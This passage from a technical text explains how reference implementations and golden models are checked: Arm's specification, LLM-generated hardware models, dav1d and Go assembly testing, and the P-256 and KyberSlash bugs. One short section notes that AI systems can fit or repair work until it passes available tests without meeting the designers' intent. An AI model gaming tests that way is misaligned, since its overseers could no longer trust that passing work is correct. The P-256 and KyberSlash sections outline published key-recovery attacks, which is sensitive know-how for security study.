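All of this assumes that the golden model is right. The most thorough public account of checking one is Alastair Reid's *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (2016). Reid was then at Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones. Arm's manuals had long described instructions in pseudocode, an informal notation for human readers, and the paper reports on a five-year project to make that pseudocode run. The "A" processors run full operating systems, and the "M" processors are small microcontrollers. Together, their specifications took up more than 6,000 pages and contained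 over 50,000 lines of pseudocode.

Correcting syntax and type errors changed about 12 percent of the lines. Reid considered these errors minor and thought few would have confused a human reader. The gaps were more serious. In some places a comment stood in for code, and writing the missing code often revealed cases that nobody had dealt with. The manual also had no pseudocode for the basic cycle in which a processor fetches an instruction, executes it and moves to the next, so Reid's team had to assemble it from English sentences scattered through the document.

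The team then ran Arm's own test suite on the specification, as if it were a processor. The suite had more than 11,000 64-bit test programs, which executed over 2.5 billion instructions. The specification eventually passed every test of individual instructions. On the larger architecture, it still failed about 1 percent of the memory tests and 2 percent of the tests that switch between 32-bit and 64-bit programs. These results exclude tests of debugging features and multiprocessor behavior, which made up nearly half of the full suite.

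A failed test did not always mean the specification was wrong. In one case the pseudocode and the English text disagreed. The test had originally followed the pseudocode, but someone had changed it to match Arm's reference simulator, which followed the English. The architects told Reid that the pseudocode was right, so Arm had to correct the text, the test and the simulator. If the team had trusted the simulator as the golden model, it would have changed the correct pseudocode to match it.

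Many of the microcontroller tests turned out to rely on behavior that Arm labels UNPREDICTABLE. The specification deliberately leaves the results of such instructions open, within limits such as not giving a program extra privileges. The tests had passed because the processors Arm had tried them on happened to behave as the test writers expected.

Other methods found subtler mistakes. Random instruction sequences exposed an error in an instruction that checks whether a program may access a memory location. Reid also traced how data flowed through the specification of the new security features to find ways secrets could leak during an interrupt. This revealed mistakes in the specification and some possible attacks that the architects had not considered, which would have worked even on a processor that matched the specification.

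Arm also used bounded model checking to compare five processors under development with the specification. This method covers all inputs for executions up to a certain length. The checks found bugs in the processors but none in the published specification. They also revealed that Reid's team had misunderstood a rule about UNPREDICTABLE instructions. Ordinary tests had missed this because almost any result of such an instruction is acceptable.

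### Proving properties of the specification

All these comparisons can miss common-mode errors, because people write the tests and design the processors from the same manual. Reid's next project, *Who guards the guards?* (2017), therefore used a different kind of description. Reid wrote general statements that should hold for the entire microcontroller specification and had a computer try to prove them.

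One of the statements concerns lockup, a state in which the processor stops because it has hit a fault it can't report. According to the manual, a processor can leave lockup only if it undergoes one of two kinds of reset, enters debug mode, or is interrupted by a more urgent exception. Reid turned this into a condition on a single step of the processor. If the processor was in lockup before the step and isn't afterward, one of those events must have occurred during the step.

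There were 61 such statements. Reid calls 38 of them invariants, meaning that they should be true at all times. The other 23, like the one about lockup, apply to particular steps. The proof that an invariant always holds has two parts:

1. It is true immediately after the processor powers on.
2. If all the invariants are true before a step, this one is true after it.

Reid's software converted the 15,000-line specification into a logical formula and gave it to Z3, an automatic solver that Lean's creator, de Moura, developed with Nikolaj Bjørner. Reid reports in *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification* that the formula had about 500,000 lines with the processor's security features turned off and 750,000 with them on. When the specification can break a rule, Z3 produces a counterexample, a starting state from which it does so.

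There were 315 things to prove, including routine checks such as whether an array index stays in range. Z3 proved 299 of them. Three failed, probably because Reid had not yet written down all the necessary invariants, and 13 timed out. Seven of those 13 were invariants. The second part of the proof assumes all the invariants, so Reid did not yet consider the results sound and used the tool mainly to find bugs.

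The paper found 12 bugs in the specification's pseudocode, which Arm had already tested extensively, and nine problems in the English text. Some were ordinary programming mistakes, such as an uninitialized variable or a check that came after the action it was meant to guard. Parts of the debugging code ignored the signal that turns debugging off. A variable that was true for "secure" was passed to a function that expected true to mean "not secure". The most serious bug appeared when the security features were turned off. The specification then treated some memory accesses as secure, although all of them should have been non-secure.

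Several of the problems in the English text were ambiguities. One was an error, a rule about lockup that nobody had updated from the previous architecture. Arm fixed all 12 bugs in the pseudocode. None had affected a processor, because Arm's engineers also used the English text and large test suites. Someone who verified software using only the pseudocode would not have had that protection.

Reid compares the 61 statements to a country's constitution, which people can read, and the specification to its laws, which are too long to review effectively. This is a problem for the idea of reviewing the clear version instead of the fast one. Even for a microcontroller, the clear version is 15,000 lines, so long that its reviewers wanted a shorter document to check it against. The shorter document doesn't replace the clear version, since Reid wrote no statement requiring the ADD instruction to add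 and relied on the existing tests for that.

### Golden models written by language models

Writing a golden model takes an engineer who understands both the hardware and the simulation software, and researchers have tried giving the job to language models. *ChatModel* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses several language-model agents to turn a written description of a circuit into a golden model in SystemC, a C++ library for simulating hardware. The agents split the description into modules, then write and test the smallest modules before the ones that contain them. For a circuit that filters images, they would start with its multiplier and adder. If a module fails its tests, another agent reads the logs and tries to repair it, up to six times.

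Ye and colleagues tried the system on 300 designs, of which 94 were their own and the rest came from two public collections, VerilogEval and RTLLM. They gave each method five attempts per design and estimated how often at least one would pass all the tests:

| Language model | Plain prompt, all designs | ChatModel, all designs | Plain prompt, the 94 new designs | ChatModel, the 94 new designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
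| GPT-4o | 31% | 90% | 19% | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 88% | 25% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 80% | 21% | 71% |

The plain prompts did worst on large designs, where breaking the work into modules helped most. These language models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better with either method.

The comparison favors ChatModel, though, because its agents could use test results to repair their work, while the plain prompts included no such feedback. If the same tests also produced the final scores, as the description suggests, some of the gain may come from fitting the tests. The user also has to supply those tests with correct answers, and producing correct answers for a new chip is much of what engineers want a golden model for. Zheng and colleagues see this problem across the field, where AI-written tests, repairs and proofs can satisfy the available checks without fully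 capturing what the designers intended.

Ye and colleagues also report that ChatModel made engineers about seven times faster, but they compared only one engineer using it with one working without AI, on four designs.

*ChipBench* (2026) compares the golden model that a language model writes, in Python or C++, with a trusted hardware design on more than 1,000 random inputs. This works for exercises that already have a solution, but the trusted design can be wrong. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) identifies problems in VerilogEval, RTLLM and ChipBench whose reference design or test contradicts the written requirements. Its method produces circuits proven to meet a formal version of the requirements, and on the contradictory problems all of these circuits failed the official test. An AI system that revises its circuit until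 it passes such a test can end up copying the mistake.

In this work, language models often make errors in details that ordinary programs leave implicit. *BEHAVE* (2026) lists the width of each number, what happens on overflow and the initial state as details that a golden model must make explicit. For example, 200 + 100 is 300 in Python but wraps around to 44 in an 8-bit circuit, so a careless Python model would make a correct circuit look faulty. The agent in *BEHAVE* therefore writes its golden models in a restricted language with defined types. Its comparison also matches each result to the input that produced it, so a circuit may take a few more or fewer clock cycles where the task permits.

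In one example from *VHDLSuite* (2026), a language model wrote both a circuit and its test, and miscalculated an expected value in the test. The value stayed wrong through three versions, and correcting it was the only substantive change in the fourth. Other tests read the circuit's output on the wrong clock edge. *VHDLSuite* recommends computing expected values with a short reference algorithm instead of typing them in, but notes that this helps little with circuits such as complex state machines, which have no concise description to compute from.

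In *AutoVeriFix* (2025), a language model first writes a golden model in Python from the description, and the system uses it to correct the hardware code that the language model writes next. The reasoning is that language models write Python more reliably than hardware code because they have seen a great deal of it in training. That seems plausible, but the Python can still be wrong. *Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation* (2026) calls such a stand-in a "silver reference". As with Davis and Weyuker's pseudo-oracles, a disagreement between the reference and the hardware code doesn't show which is wrong. The paper's own method avoids this problem by starting from a golden model that engineers already trust and using the language model only to generate test inputs.

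## Assembly code in the dav1d video decoder and Go's cryptography library

Programmers can test hand-written assembly much faster than engineers can test a processor design in simulation, because the assembly already runs at full speed on real hardware. Comparing a short routine with its reference implementation a billion times may take only seconds. Even so, a mistake in Go's cryptography library went unnoticed for more than a year because it affected about one random input in four billion.

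### One C function, many assembly versions

dav1d decodes AV1, a royalty-free video format. VLC, Firefox, Chrome, Android and Windows are among the products that use it when a device has no hardware AV1 decoder. According to the release announcement *dav1d 1.5.4*, it is probably on billions of devices. Debian counts 241,737 lines of assembly and 43,414 lines of C in version 1.5.3.

dav1d has so much assembly because one C function can have ten or more faster assembly versions. For example, dav1d uses an 8-tap filter when something in the picture has moved by a fraction of a pixel. The core of the C version is a single expression that multiplies eight neighboring pixels by eight weights and adds the results. According to dav1d's release notes, *NEWS*, the filter has SSSE3, AVX2 and AVX-512 versions for x86 processors, using instructions that work on 16, 32 and 64 bytes at a time. Arm processors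 have several more versions, and dav1d 1.5.4 adds RISC-V. When dav1d starts, it checks which instructions the processor supports and picks the best version available.

AV1 video can use 8, 10 or 12 bits for each color value. In C, the same source code covers all three, and the compiler translates it once for 8-bit video and once for 10-bit and 12-bit video. Programmers usually write separate assembly code for each of these two cases. On RISC-V, the length of vectors, the groups of numbers that one instruction handles, differs from chip to chip, so some functions have an extra version for 512-bit vectors.

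The speed gained from assembly varies widely. In sample timings from VideoLAN's *checkasm*, one decoding function takes 44.1 processor cycles in C, 14.6 with the older SSE2 instructions and 12.8 with AVX2. Another gains nothing from SSE2, taking 7.4 cycles compared with 7.1 in C. On current RISC-V machines, dav1d as a whole runs at least twice as fast with assembly as with C alone.

Only part of the 43,414 lines of C is reference code. Much of the C reads file headers, manages memory or coordinates threads, and some of it belongs to the tests and a demonstration player. Most of this has no assembly counterpart, so it is the production code and somebody has to review it directly. dav1d's developers have fixed bugs that include a deadlock, a race between threads and an integer overflow on extremely large frames. Comparing the C with the assembly on small blocks of pixels would be unlikely to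 find any of these.

AV1 has its own specification and reference decoder, which take precedence over dav1d's C code. Version 0.6.0 of dav1d fixed "rare mismatches against the reference decoder", notably in clipping, which forces out-of-range values back into range. Only a comparison with the reference decoder can expose a mistake that dav1d's C and assembly code share.

### What a checkasm test does

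A tool called checkasm compares the assembly code with the reference implementation. Video programmers developed it in several projects, each with its own copy, and VideoLAN, the nonprofit behind VLC and dav1d, now publishes a shared version. The test in VideoLAN's *loopfilter.c* (2018) is a good example because purely random inputs would work badly there.

Video formats compress pictures in rectangular blocks, which can leave visible seams. The loop filter smooths the seams but must not blur real edges in the picture, so it first checks the pixels on both sides. For 8-bit video, it applies its widest smoothing only if the six pixels beyond the seam on each side differ by at most 1 from the pixel next to the seam. A random pixel has at most 3 chances in 256 of being that close. The chance for all twelve is at most (3/256)¹², or less than one in 10²³, so a test with random pixels would almost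 never reach the wide-smoothing code.

The input generator in *loopfilter.c* instead chooses among four patterns for each line of pixels. One is fully random, and the others have a long flat stretch, a short flat stretch, or more gradual changes around the seam. In the flat stretches of an 8-bit test, it draws each difference from −2, −1, 0 and 1. Since −2 is just outside the limit, the test covers both outcomes of the decision, and all twelve pixels stay within the limit about 3 percent of the time.

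The rest of the test is short:

1. It copies the pixels, so that both versions start with the same picture.
2. It calls the C function on one copy and the assembly function on the other.
3. It compares the two results pixel by pixel and fails if any pixel differs.
4. It measures how long the functions take.

The comparison requires an exact match, partly because a decoder builds most frames from earlier ones, so an error of a single shade could spread to later frames.

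If a test fails, checkasm prints its random seed so that a programmer can repeat the test with the same inputs. *Writing Tests*, a guide from the large open-source audio and video project FFmpeg, recommends inputs that mix extreme and random values, and patterns designed to stress a particular function. The tests fill the output area with a fixed value before each call. In one sample failure, the function should have written 64 bytes, but the last four still hold the filler value `aa`, which shows that it stopped too early. Tests can also check the padding around the output to catch a function that writes too far.

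An assembly function can also produce a correct picture but overwrite a number that its caller needs. Every platform has rules about which registers a function must restore before it returns. A compiler follows them automatically, but an assembly programmer has to do so by hand. After calling the assembly, checkasm therefore inspects the registers and the stack, the memory that functions use for temporary data.

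On x86, it also catches code that wrongly uses all 64 bits of a register holding a 32-bit argument. The upper half of the register may contain anything, but it is very often zero, as the description of FFmpeg's original version of checkasm explains, so such code usually works. The test deliberately puts junk in the upper half to expose the mistake.

These checks vary by processor. On RISC-V, checkasm can detect damage to the registers, the stack and the vector settings. On LoongArch it checks only the registers, and on PowerPC it has none of these checks. A reviewer who relied on the same C function and the same test would therefore know less about the PowerPC version than about the x86 one.

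Several assembly bugs have reached released versions of dav1d. Its developers have fixed overflows in the x86 and Arm versions of a transform, a mismatch in another x86 transform, and reads beyond the end of the permitted memory in versions 1.4.1 and 1.4.3. Comparing outputs is a poor way to find such reads because a function can load a few extra bytes, ignore them and still return the correct pixels. The program crashes only if it cannot access that memory.

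Khirnov (2023) added a rule to FFmpeg's developer guide (*doc/developer.texi*) that "All new assembly should come with checkasm tests". The rule strongly encourages tests for older assembly but doesn't require them. In a mailing-list discussion of the guide that year, a developer called checkasm "super useful" but noted that it lacked quite a few tests. Without a test, reading the C function gives a reviewer no evidence about the assembly.

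### Go's rules for cryptographic assembly

Go's developers have tried to limit the amount of assembly as well as test it. In 2020 Filippo Valsorda, who maintained Go's cryptography packages, proposed a stricter policy in *crypto: new assembly policy*. He wrote that the existing policy had "failed to make reviews manageable". Contributors had to follow more rules, but reviewers still couldn't keep up, and finished code waited for review.

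Go's current rules, published on its wiki as *AssemblyPolicy*, require every assembly function to have a reference implementation in ordinary Go and tests that run the two side by side. The assembly should come in units of 25 to 75 lines, with Go code handling the higher-level logic. Contributors must justify the assembly with benchmarks, and should choose a small amount that brings a 50 percent speedup over twice as much that brings 55 percent. Unless Go's security team takes responsibility for a piece of assembly, an outside contributor must commit to maintaining it. If a change becomes necessary and the maintainer is unavailable, the team removes the code. The project's automatic tests must run every assembly version on a machine that supports its instructions.

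The requirement for small units makes comparisons more informative. Some of Go's older assembly had a single entry point for multiplying a point on an elliptic curve by a number, a calculation that takes thousands of steps. Valsorda wanted to break such code into a dozen or so functions, each with its own Go counterpart. He also ruled out references that divide large numbers into 32-bit pieces when the assembly uses 64-bit pieces. A tester can compare the final results of two such programs but can't directly compare their intermediate steps.

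The policy favors programs that generate assembly over long files written by hand, and some contributors objected. One compared two ways of speeding up the AES cipher. The hand-written version had 124 lines of assembly, while the other had a 298-line generator plus 740 lines of assembly, which the contributor said would take much longer to review. Michael McLoughlin, who wrote a tool for generating assembly from Go, measured the generated version as about twice as fast on large inputs. The policy now calls for generators only for "non-trivial amounts" of assembly.

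Valsorda (2022), in *crypto/elliptic P-256 assembly code and AssemblyPolicy updates*, wrote that most assembly from before the policy did not comply with it. His example was AES-GCM, a standard way of encrypting data, whose assembly had no side-by-side test against a Go reference. The wiki page still says that not all of the library complies. An earlier text, Go's *Assembly Policy*, required contributors to test "and fuzz" the two versions side by side. Fuzzing uses a program to keep generating new inputs in search of a difference. The current text is slightly weaker and requires only testing.

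Sometimes the best option is to delete the assembly. In 2022, Valsorda announced that the team would disable the assembly for P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, on IBM's POWER and mainframe processors unless its owners adapted it within about six weeks. Paul Murphy of IBM tried replacing the POWER assembly with Go code from a formally verified generator. One operation became 13 percent slower, which Valsorda called "excellent". Another took nearly five times as long, mainly because the Go version lacked a precomputed table, which Valsorda offered to add.

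Removing the assembly leaves less code to compare, but users still depend on the Go compiler. In October 2026, Go's *Release dashboard* (2026) listed fixes for compiler bugs, including one that could discard a write to memory.

### The P-256 subtraction bug

In 2017, a colleague of Valsorda's at the internet company Cloudflare found a valid security certificate that Go rejected. The cause was a bug in the assembly routine `p256SubInternal`, which subtracts one number from another in calculations on P-256.

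These calculations use whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime slightly smaller than 2²⁵⁶. If *a* − *b* is negative, the program adds *p* to bring it back into range. A 256-bit number takes up four 64-bit registers, and the routine subtracts them in order, borrowing from the next register as in column subtraction by hand.

To keep its running time from revealing secrets, the routine never branches. It always calculates both possible answers and then selects one:

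```
d = a - b        (wraps around by 2^256 if a < b)
e = d + p        (drops any overflow beyond 2^256)
result = d if a >= b, otherwise e
```

The choice should depend only on whether the subtraction in the first line borrowed. But the programmer used an instruction that also adds the carry from the second line, which is 1 if *d* + *p* overflowed and 0 otherwise. The selection that follows tests the opposite of the right condition, which makes up for the first mistake whenever the carry is 1. *The PARIS256 Attack* (Devlin and Valsorda, 2018) describes the two bugs as compensating for each other.

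A smaller version makes this easier to follow. Let the registers hold numbers from 0 to 99 and let *p* be 97. A borrow counts as −1. The faulty routine returns *d* if the borrow and carry add up to anything but zero, and *e* if they add up to zero:

| *a* | *b* | *d* | *e* | Borrow + carry | Returned | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 27 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 50 | 70 | 67 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 67 | 67 |
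| 50 | 49 | 1 | 98 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 98 | 1 |

The last row fails because 1 + 97 is 98, which doesn't overflow. This happens whenever *a* − *b* is 0, 1 or 2, which is less than the gap of 3 between 97 and 100. For the real curve, the gap is 2²⁵⁶ − *p*, which is almost exactly 2²²⁴. The chance that random numbers cause the failure is about 2²²⁴ / 2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻³², or one in 4.3 billion.

The returned value, 98, is the correct answer plus 97, so the two are equivalent modulo 97. Later steps can sometimes correct an error like this. When Devlin and Valsorda searched for inputs that would trigger the bug, they got frequent false positives, which they had to discard by comparing the final results of the faulty and corrected programs.

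If each random test has a 2⁻³² chance of triggering the fault, the chance that *n* independent tests trigger it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 2⁻³²)ⁿ

| Random subtractions tested | Chance of triggering the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.02% |
| 1 billion | 21% |
| 4.3 billion | 63% |
| 13 billion | 95% |

A run of a million random tests would miss this fault 9,998 times in 10,000. For a 95 percent chance of finding it, the number of tests *n* has to be about 2³² times the natural logarithm of 20, or 12.9 billion. If one comparison takes ten nanoseconds and the test can call the subtraction directly, that takes about two minutes on a single processor core. A test that has to go through a complete elliptic-curve multiplication takes far longer, although it performs many subtractions each time.

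With direct access to the routine, a tester could have exposed the bug by subtracting any number from itself, instead of trying billions of inputs. This subtraction makes *d* zero, and adding *p* to zero does not overflow, so the faulty routine returns *p* instead of 0. The test would have needed to compare the exact numbers rather than treat *p* and 0 as equivalent. This is a strong argument for Go's later insistence on small units with their own references.

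*crypto/elliptic* (Krasnov, 2017) corrected the routine by changing five instructions. The patch also added two test cases, each of which runs the complete multiplication on fixed inputs with a known answer. *Go 1.7.6 and Go 1.8.2 are released* (Broadfoot, 2017) announced the corrected versions on May 23. The fault had been present since version 1.6.0, according to Go's vulnerability record (2022).

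### From a rare error to a stolen key

The odds of one in 4.3 billion apply to random inputs, but an attacker can choose inputs. Adam Langley, a cryptographer who worked on Go, thought an exploit was unlikely but said that one "would be a cool paper", which Devlin and Valsorda then wrote.

Their attack works on servers that keep one secret key and multiply it by points that anyone can send. Go's multiplication processes the key in groups of about five bits. For each group, the attackers search for a point that triggers the faulty subtraction only when the group has one particular value. They send the point in an encrypted message. If the server fails to decrypt the message, they know the group has that value and move on to the next one.

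A key has 52 groups, and each takes 16 points on average, so the attackers need a little over 800 messages. Finding the points takes less than 5,000 hours of processor time, which Devlin and Valsorda priced at under $50 from a cloud provider. They recovered a full key from a simple test server that used a popular library for encrypted web tokens.

Devlin and Valsorda later learned that other researchers had published a very similar attack in 2011 against a bug in OpenSSL that people had also considered unexploitable. A low failure rate on random inputs is therefore weak evidence that cryptographic code is safe, and a reviewer has to check whether the input generator covers the cases an attacker would look for.

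### Breaking the assembly on purpose

Programmers often look for gaps in their tests by measuring coverage, or which lines the tests execute. This doesn't work for code like `p256SubInternal`, which executes every instruction on every input, so that a single subtraction gives full coverage. If *a* were much larger than *b* in every test, the tests would appear to cover the calculation of *e*, even though the routine discarded *e* every time.

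In 2019, Valsorda first tried to record the carry and other flags while the tests ran, which almost worked. Valsorda's *Go Assembly Mutation Testing* (2025) instead applies mutation testing to the assembly, using a tool that alters one instruction at a time.

Consider adding two-digit numbers in decimal. To work out 47 + 25, a program adds 7 and 5, writes down 2 and carries 1. It then adds 4, 2 and the carry to get 7. There are two natural ways to break the second step:

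| How the program adds the tens | 47 + 25 | 41 + 25 |
|---|---|---|
| With the carry (correct) | 72 | 66 |
| Never adding a carry | 62 | 66 |
| Always adding a carry | 72 | 76 |

If the tests contain only sums like 41 + 25, the program that never adds a carry passes all of them. The programmer then knows that no test depends on a carry at that step.

On 64-bit Arm processors, the instruction `ADCS` adds two registers and the carry flag, which Valsorda's notation calls C. The two mutations look like this:

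```
Original:       ADCS Xn, Xm, Xd     Xd = Xn + Xm + C

Never carry:    ADDS Xn, Xm, Xd     Xd = Xn + Xm

Always carry:   SUBS ZR, ZR, ZR     set C to 1
                ADCS Xn, Xm, Xd     Xd = Xn + Xm + 1
```

Each mutation must leave everything else unchanged. If it damaged another register, the tests might fail for that reason, and the tool would wrongly report that they covered the carry. `ADC` adds the carry without changing any flags, so a mutation can't set the carry flag beforehand, because later code might need its old value. Valsorda's tool instead performs a plain addition and then adds 1 to the result. If an instruction selects one of two values, the tool makes it always select the same one.

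Valsorda planned to edit the source files, but Russ Cox, another Go developer, suggested instead changing the assembler, which translates assembly into machine code. The modified assembler can print a numbered list of instructions and replace any of them. The tool makes one replacement, runs the short tests, and runs the full tests only if the short ones pass.

Valsorda tried mutation testing on the Arm version of Go's P-256 code, which other programmers had adapted from the x86 version. The testing found untested instructions in several places, including `p256SubInternal`, the routine that had the bug eight years earlier. The log from FiloSottile (2025) lists 39 instructions with at least one mutation that no test detected.

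Some of the 39 may be harmless. A mutation that discards a carry has no effect if no later instruction reads it, so no test could catch the change. Others probably reveal real gaps in the tests. One instruction in the log adds zero and a carry to a 64-bit word. The tests failed when the carry was always 1 but passed when it was always 0. This fits the step that adds *p* to *d*. The third of the four 64-bit words of *p* is zero, so the third word of *d* changes only if adding the second words overflows. The second word of *p* is 2³² − 1, and adding it to a random 64-bit number overflows about once in 2³² tries. Random tests would almost never reach that case, for the same reason they missed the bug in 2017.

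These findings mean that Go's tests would still pass if the Arm code were wrong in those places, not that the code is wrong. Valsorda reports that writing the missing tests is tedious and sometimes very hard, because the rare case can lie deep inside a function and the tester has to find an input to the function that reaches it. He takes this as another sign that the code should be split into smaller pieces.

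Valsorda called his changes to the assembler a prototype and planned to introduce the testing framework in Go 1.26. That version was out by October 2026, but it is unclear whether it included the framework.

Even the prototype's log would help a reviewer who hoped to read the Go reference and skip the assembly. The instruction numbers in the Arm file go past 1,200, and the reviewer could start with the 39 instructions that the tests don't fully check. Other errors could remain, because the tool alters only instructions that depend on a flag. It doesn't try a wrong constant or register, and a test that catches a missing carry may still miss those errors.

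## The timing leak in Kyber's reference code

Go's P-256 bug was in hand-written assembly, but in 2023 cryptographers found a fault in the readable code for Kyber, a new encryption method. The official version optimized for Intel processors did not have this fault.

Kyber came out of a project that the US standards institute NIST began in 2016 to find encryption and signature methods that quantum computers can't break. NIST's *Optical Media*, a page from its call for proposals, required every submission to include a reference implementation and one optimized for 64-bit Intel processors, both in C. The reference implementation had to put clarity ahead of efficiency and follow the written description of the algorithm. Submitters also had to supply test inputs with the correct outputs. NIST accepted 69 submissions as complete.

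### The quality of the submitted code

Kannwischer, Schwabe and colleagues, in *Improving Software Quality in Cryptography Standardization Projects*, describe what they found when they tried to reuse this code. They collected implementations of 17 of the submitted methods in a project called PQClean, and almost every method needed repairs. These were some of the problems:

| Problem | Methods affected, out of 17 |
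|---|---|
| Assumes a particular byte order | 9 |
| Assumes particular integer sizes | 9 |
| Memory-safety errors | 7 |
| Code that never runs | 7 |
| Running time may depend on secrets | 4 |

One reference implementation read its public key from past the end of the array that held the secret key, which worked only if the public key happened to come next in memory. Another contained a function that returned the address of a local array, which stops existing when the function ends. This did no harm because nothing called the function.

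Kannwischer and colleagues think NIST should have provided a thorough set of tests well before the deadline. They don't blame the cryptographers, who are not all software engineers. NIST's earlier competition for the SHA-3 hash function had the same problem. Nicky Mouha and others found 68 bugs in 41 of 86 reference implementations from that competition, and NIST's own tests had caught none of them.

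They also point out that people wanted incompatible things from a reference. It was supposed to explain the algorithm, but programmers also measured its speed, based optimized versions on it and put it into experimental products. Code in a product must not reveal secrets through its running time, and the precautions against this can make the code harder to read. Kyber's designers had taken the usual precautions, so no branch or memory address in their reference depended on a secret.

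### A division by 3,329

With Kyber, a sender uses the recipient's public key to encrypt a random 256-bit message, from which both sides compute a shared key. NIST has since standardized the method as ML-KEM. The sender represents each bit of the message as a number, 0 for a 0 and 1,665 for a 1, and disguises it with small random errors. The arithmetic wraps around at 3,329, so 3,328 is next to 0. After decrypting, the recipient has to decide whether each number is closer to 0 or to 1,665. The reference did it in one line:

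```c
t = (((t << 1) + KYBER_Q/2)/KYBER_Q) & 1;
```

`KYBER_Q` is 3,329, and `t << 1` doubles `t`. Division in C drops the fraction, and `& 1` keeps the last bit of the answer. If `t` is 1,700, the line divides 5,064 by 3,329 and gets 1. If `t` is 100, it gets 0. If `t` is 3,300, it gets 2, whose last bit is 0. This is right because 3,300 is 29 steps from 0. A reviewer can check the line in a few minutes, and it returns the correct bit for every possible `t`.

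The division can leak information about the secret `t` because processors take longer to divide some numbers than others. Compilers usually replace division by a constant with a multiplication and a shift, which take the same time for all inputs on most processors, so programmers could reasonably have expected no leak. But gcc generally keeps the division when optimizing for size, as is common for embedded devices, because a single division instruction takes up less space. According to Symbolic Software's *Security Announcement* (2023), Microsoft's compiler and gcc for 32-bit RISC-V can produce a division even with strong optimization for speed.

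*KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on several processors. On a Raspberry Pi 2, a single-board computer, code that gcc compiles for small size calls a division routine that takes 20 cycles longer once the number being divided reaches 3,329, which happens in the line above when `t` reaches 833.

### From 20 cycles to a secret key

In Kyber512, the smallest version, the secret key consists of 512 numbers from −3 to 3. An attacker can send the recipient specially made ciphertexts and measure how long each takes to decrypt. One of these ciphertexts makes a particular `t` equal to 208 − 72*s*, where *s* is one of the secret numbers:

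| *s* | `t` | Number divided by 3,329 | Division | Decoded bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 424 | 2,512 | fast | 0 |
| 0 | 208 | 2,080 | fast | 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 1,792 | fast | 0 |
| 3 | −8, which wraps to 3,321 | 8,306 | slow | 0 |

The decoded bit is 0 in every row, but the division is slow only if *s* is 3. The ciphertext makes the other 255 divisions slow whatever the key is, so they don't hide the difference. Changing 72 to 107 separates 2 and 3 from the smaller values, and similar changes identify the rest.

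Real timings are noisy, so the attacker has to repeat the measurements, for a total of up to 1.8 million decryptions. Bernstein and colleagues recovered the complete key in all ten trials, which took two to four hours each.

Four weeks after the Kyber team repaired that line, *New Vulnerability Announcement on Variable Time Kyber Implementations* (Ravi, 2023) reported more divisions of the same kind in the code that compresses a ciphertext during encryption. These divisions had seemed harmless because a ciphertext is public. But to detect tampering, a Kyber recipient's program encrypts each message again after decrypting it and checks that the result matches the ciphertext it received. An attacker who learns about this second ciphertext learns what the message was.

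To exploit this, an attacker sends a ciphertext that decrypts to one of two known messages, depending on one secret number. Re-encrypting the two messages takes different numbers of cycles, which the attacker can predict from the public key. On a Cortex-M4, a small processor for embedded devices, Bernstein and colleagues recovered a key for the larger Kyber768 in about four minutes, again in ten trials out of ten. Sending the 6,144 ciphertexts took most of that time. The target counted its own cycles in those trials. When a second device did the timing from outside, the attack took about 20 minutes and still succeeded every time. On a smartphone processor, the attack needed nearly 37 million decryptions, and Bernstein and colleagues report only one success.

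### Which versions had the division

The Kyber team fixed the first division on December 1, 2023, but did not issue a security advisory. Symbolic Software, whose Go version of Kyber contained the same line of code, learned of the problem more than two weeks later. By then, *variable-time Kyber ref software* (Bernstein, 2023) listed copies of the line in Go, C++, Rust and Java.

At least twelve libraries applied repairs, including Amazon's AWS-LC, Cloudflare's CIRCL and the general cryptography library Botan. Bernstein and colleagues did not investigate whether each library had been exploitable. PQClean also needed the repair, although its purpose was to clean up reference code. It had 22 automated tests, but its check for timing problems covered suspicious true-or-false operations, not divisions.

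The official optimized version for Intel's AVX2 instructions had no such division because its programmers had used multiplications instead. Bernstein thought they had probably done this for speed rather than security. The versions in pqm4, a collection optimized for the Cortex-M4, did have the fault. Their programmers had copied the three functions involved word for word from the reference, and the four-minute attack broke this copied code. Whether an optimized version was vulnerable therefore depended on whether its programmers had kept this part of the reference.

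Bernstein quoted a post by the cryptographer Bas Westerbaan saying that his team had avoided the AVX2 code because it was more worried about implementation mistakes. Bernstein did not question that decision, since such code is harder to review and can hide bugs, but in this case the leak was in the reference code, which is easier to review.

Copying doesn't explain every case. Bhargavan's group first noticed the division in its own Rust version, where it was blocking a proof. In a reply to Ravi, Rod Chapman described a version written without knowledge of any existing code. When he compiled it for small size, it contained 12 division instructions, some of them in the same compression steps. Valsorda, who had written another version, suggested in his reply to Bernstein that the draft standard was the reason. It described compression as a fraction with a rounding rule and left programmers to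 work out how to compute it. Dividing is the obvious way, so independently written programs could share the leak, a common-mode error that came from the specification.

### The repair and its unexplained constants

The first repair, *Updated poly_tomsg to prevent a compiler from using DIV* (cryptojedi, 2023), appeared under the username of Peter Schwabe, one of Kyber's designers and a co-author of the PQClean paper. It turns the old line into a comment and replaces it with these:

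```c
t <<= 1;
t += 1665;
t *= 80635;
t >>= 28;
t &= 1;
```

Shifting right by 28 places divides by 2²⁸, and 80,635/2²⁸ is very close to 1/3,329. The programmer has replaced division by 3,329 with a multiplication and a shift, a change the compiler usually makes.

The new lines are harder to check. The fraction is slightly too small, so the result can be wrong when the exact answer is a whole number. If `t` is 2,497, the old line divides 6,658 by 3,329 and gets exactly 2, so the bit is 0. Multiplying 6,658 by 80,635 and shifting gives 1, so the bit would be 1. Adding 1,665 instead of the old 1,664 avoids the error, but the code includes no explanation of this.

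The second repair added three more large constants. Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, replying to Ravi, tried to guess where all the constants came from. He worked out 1,665 but wrote that 80,635 "has unclear origins". Westerbaan explained it within an hour, and Kobeissi gave the constants clearer names in his own version. Bernstein suggested putting all the divisions into one function with detailed comments, and advised programmers to test it on every possible input. Because `t` has only 3,329 possible values, a computer can do this almost instantly, using the old line as a reference for the new code below it.

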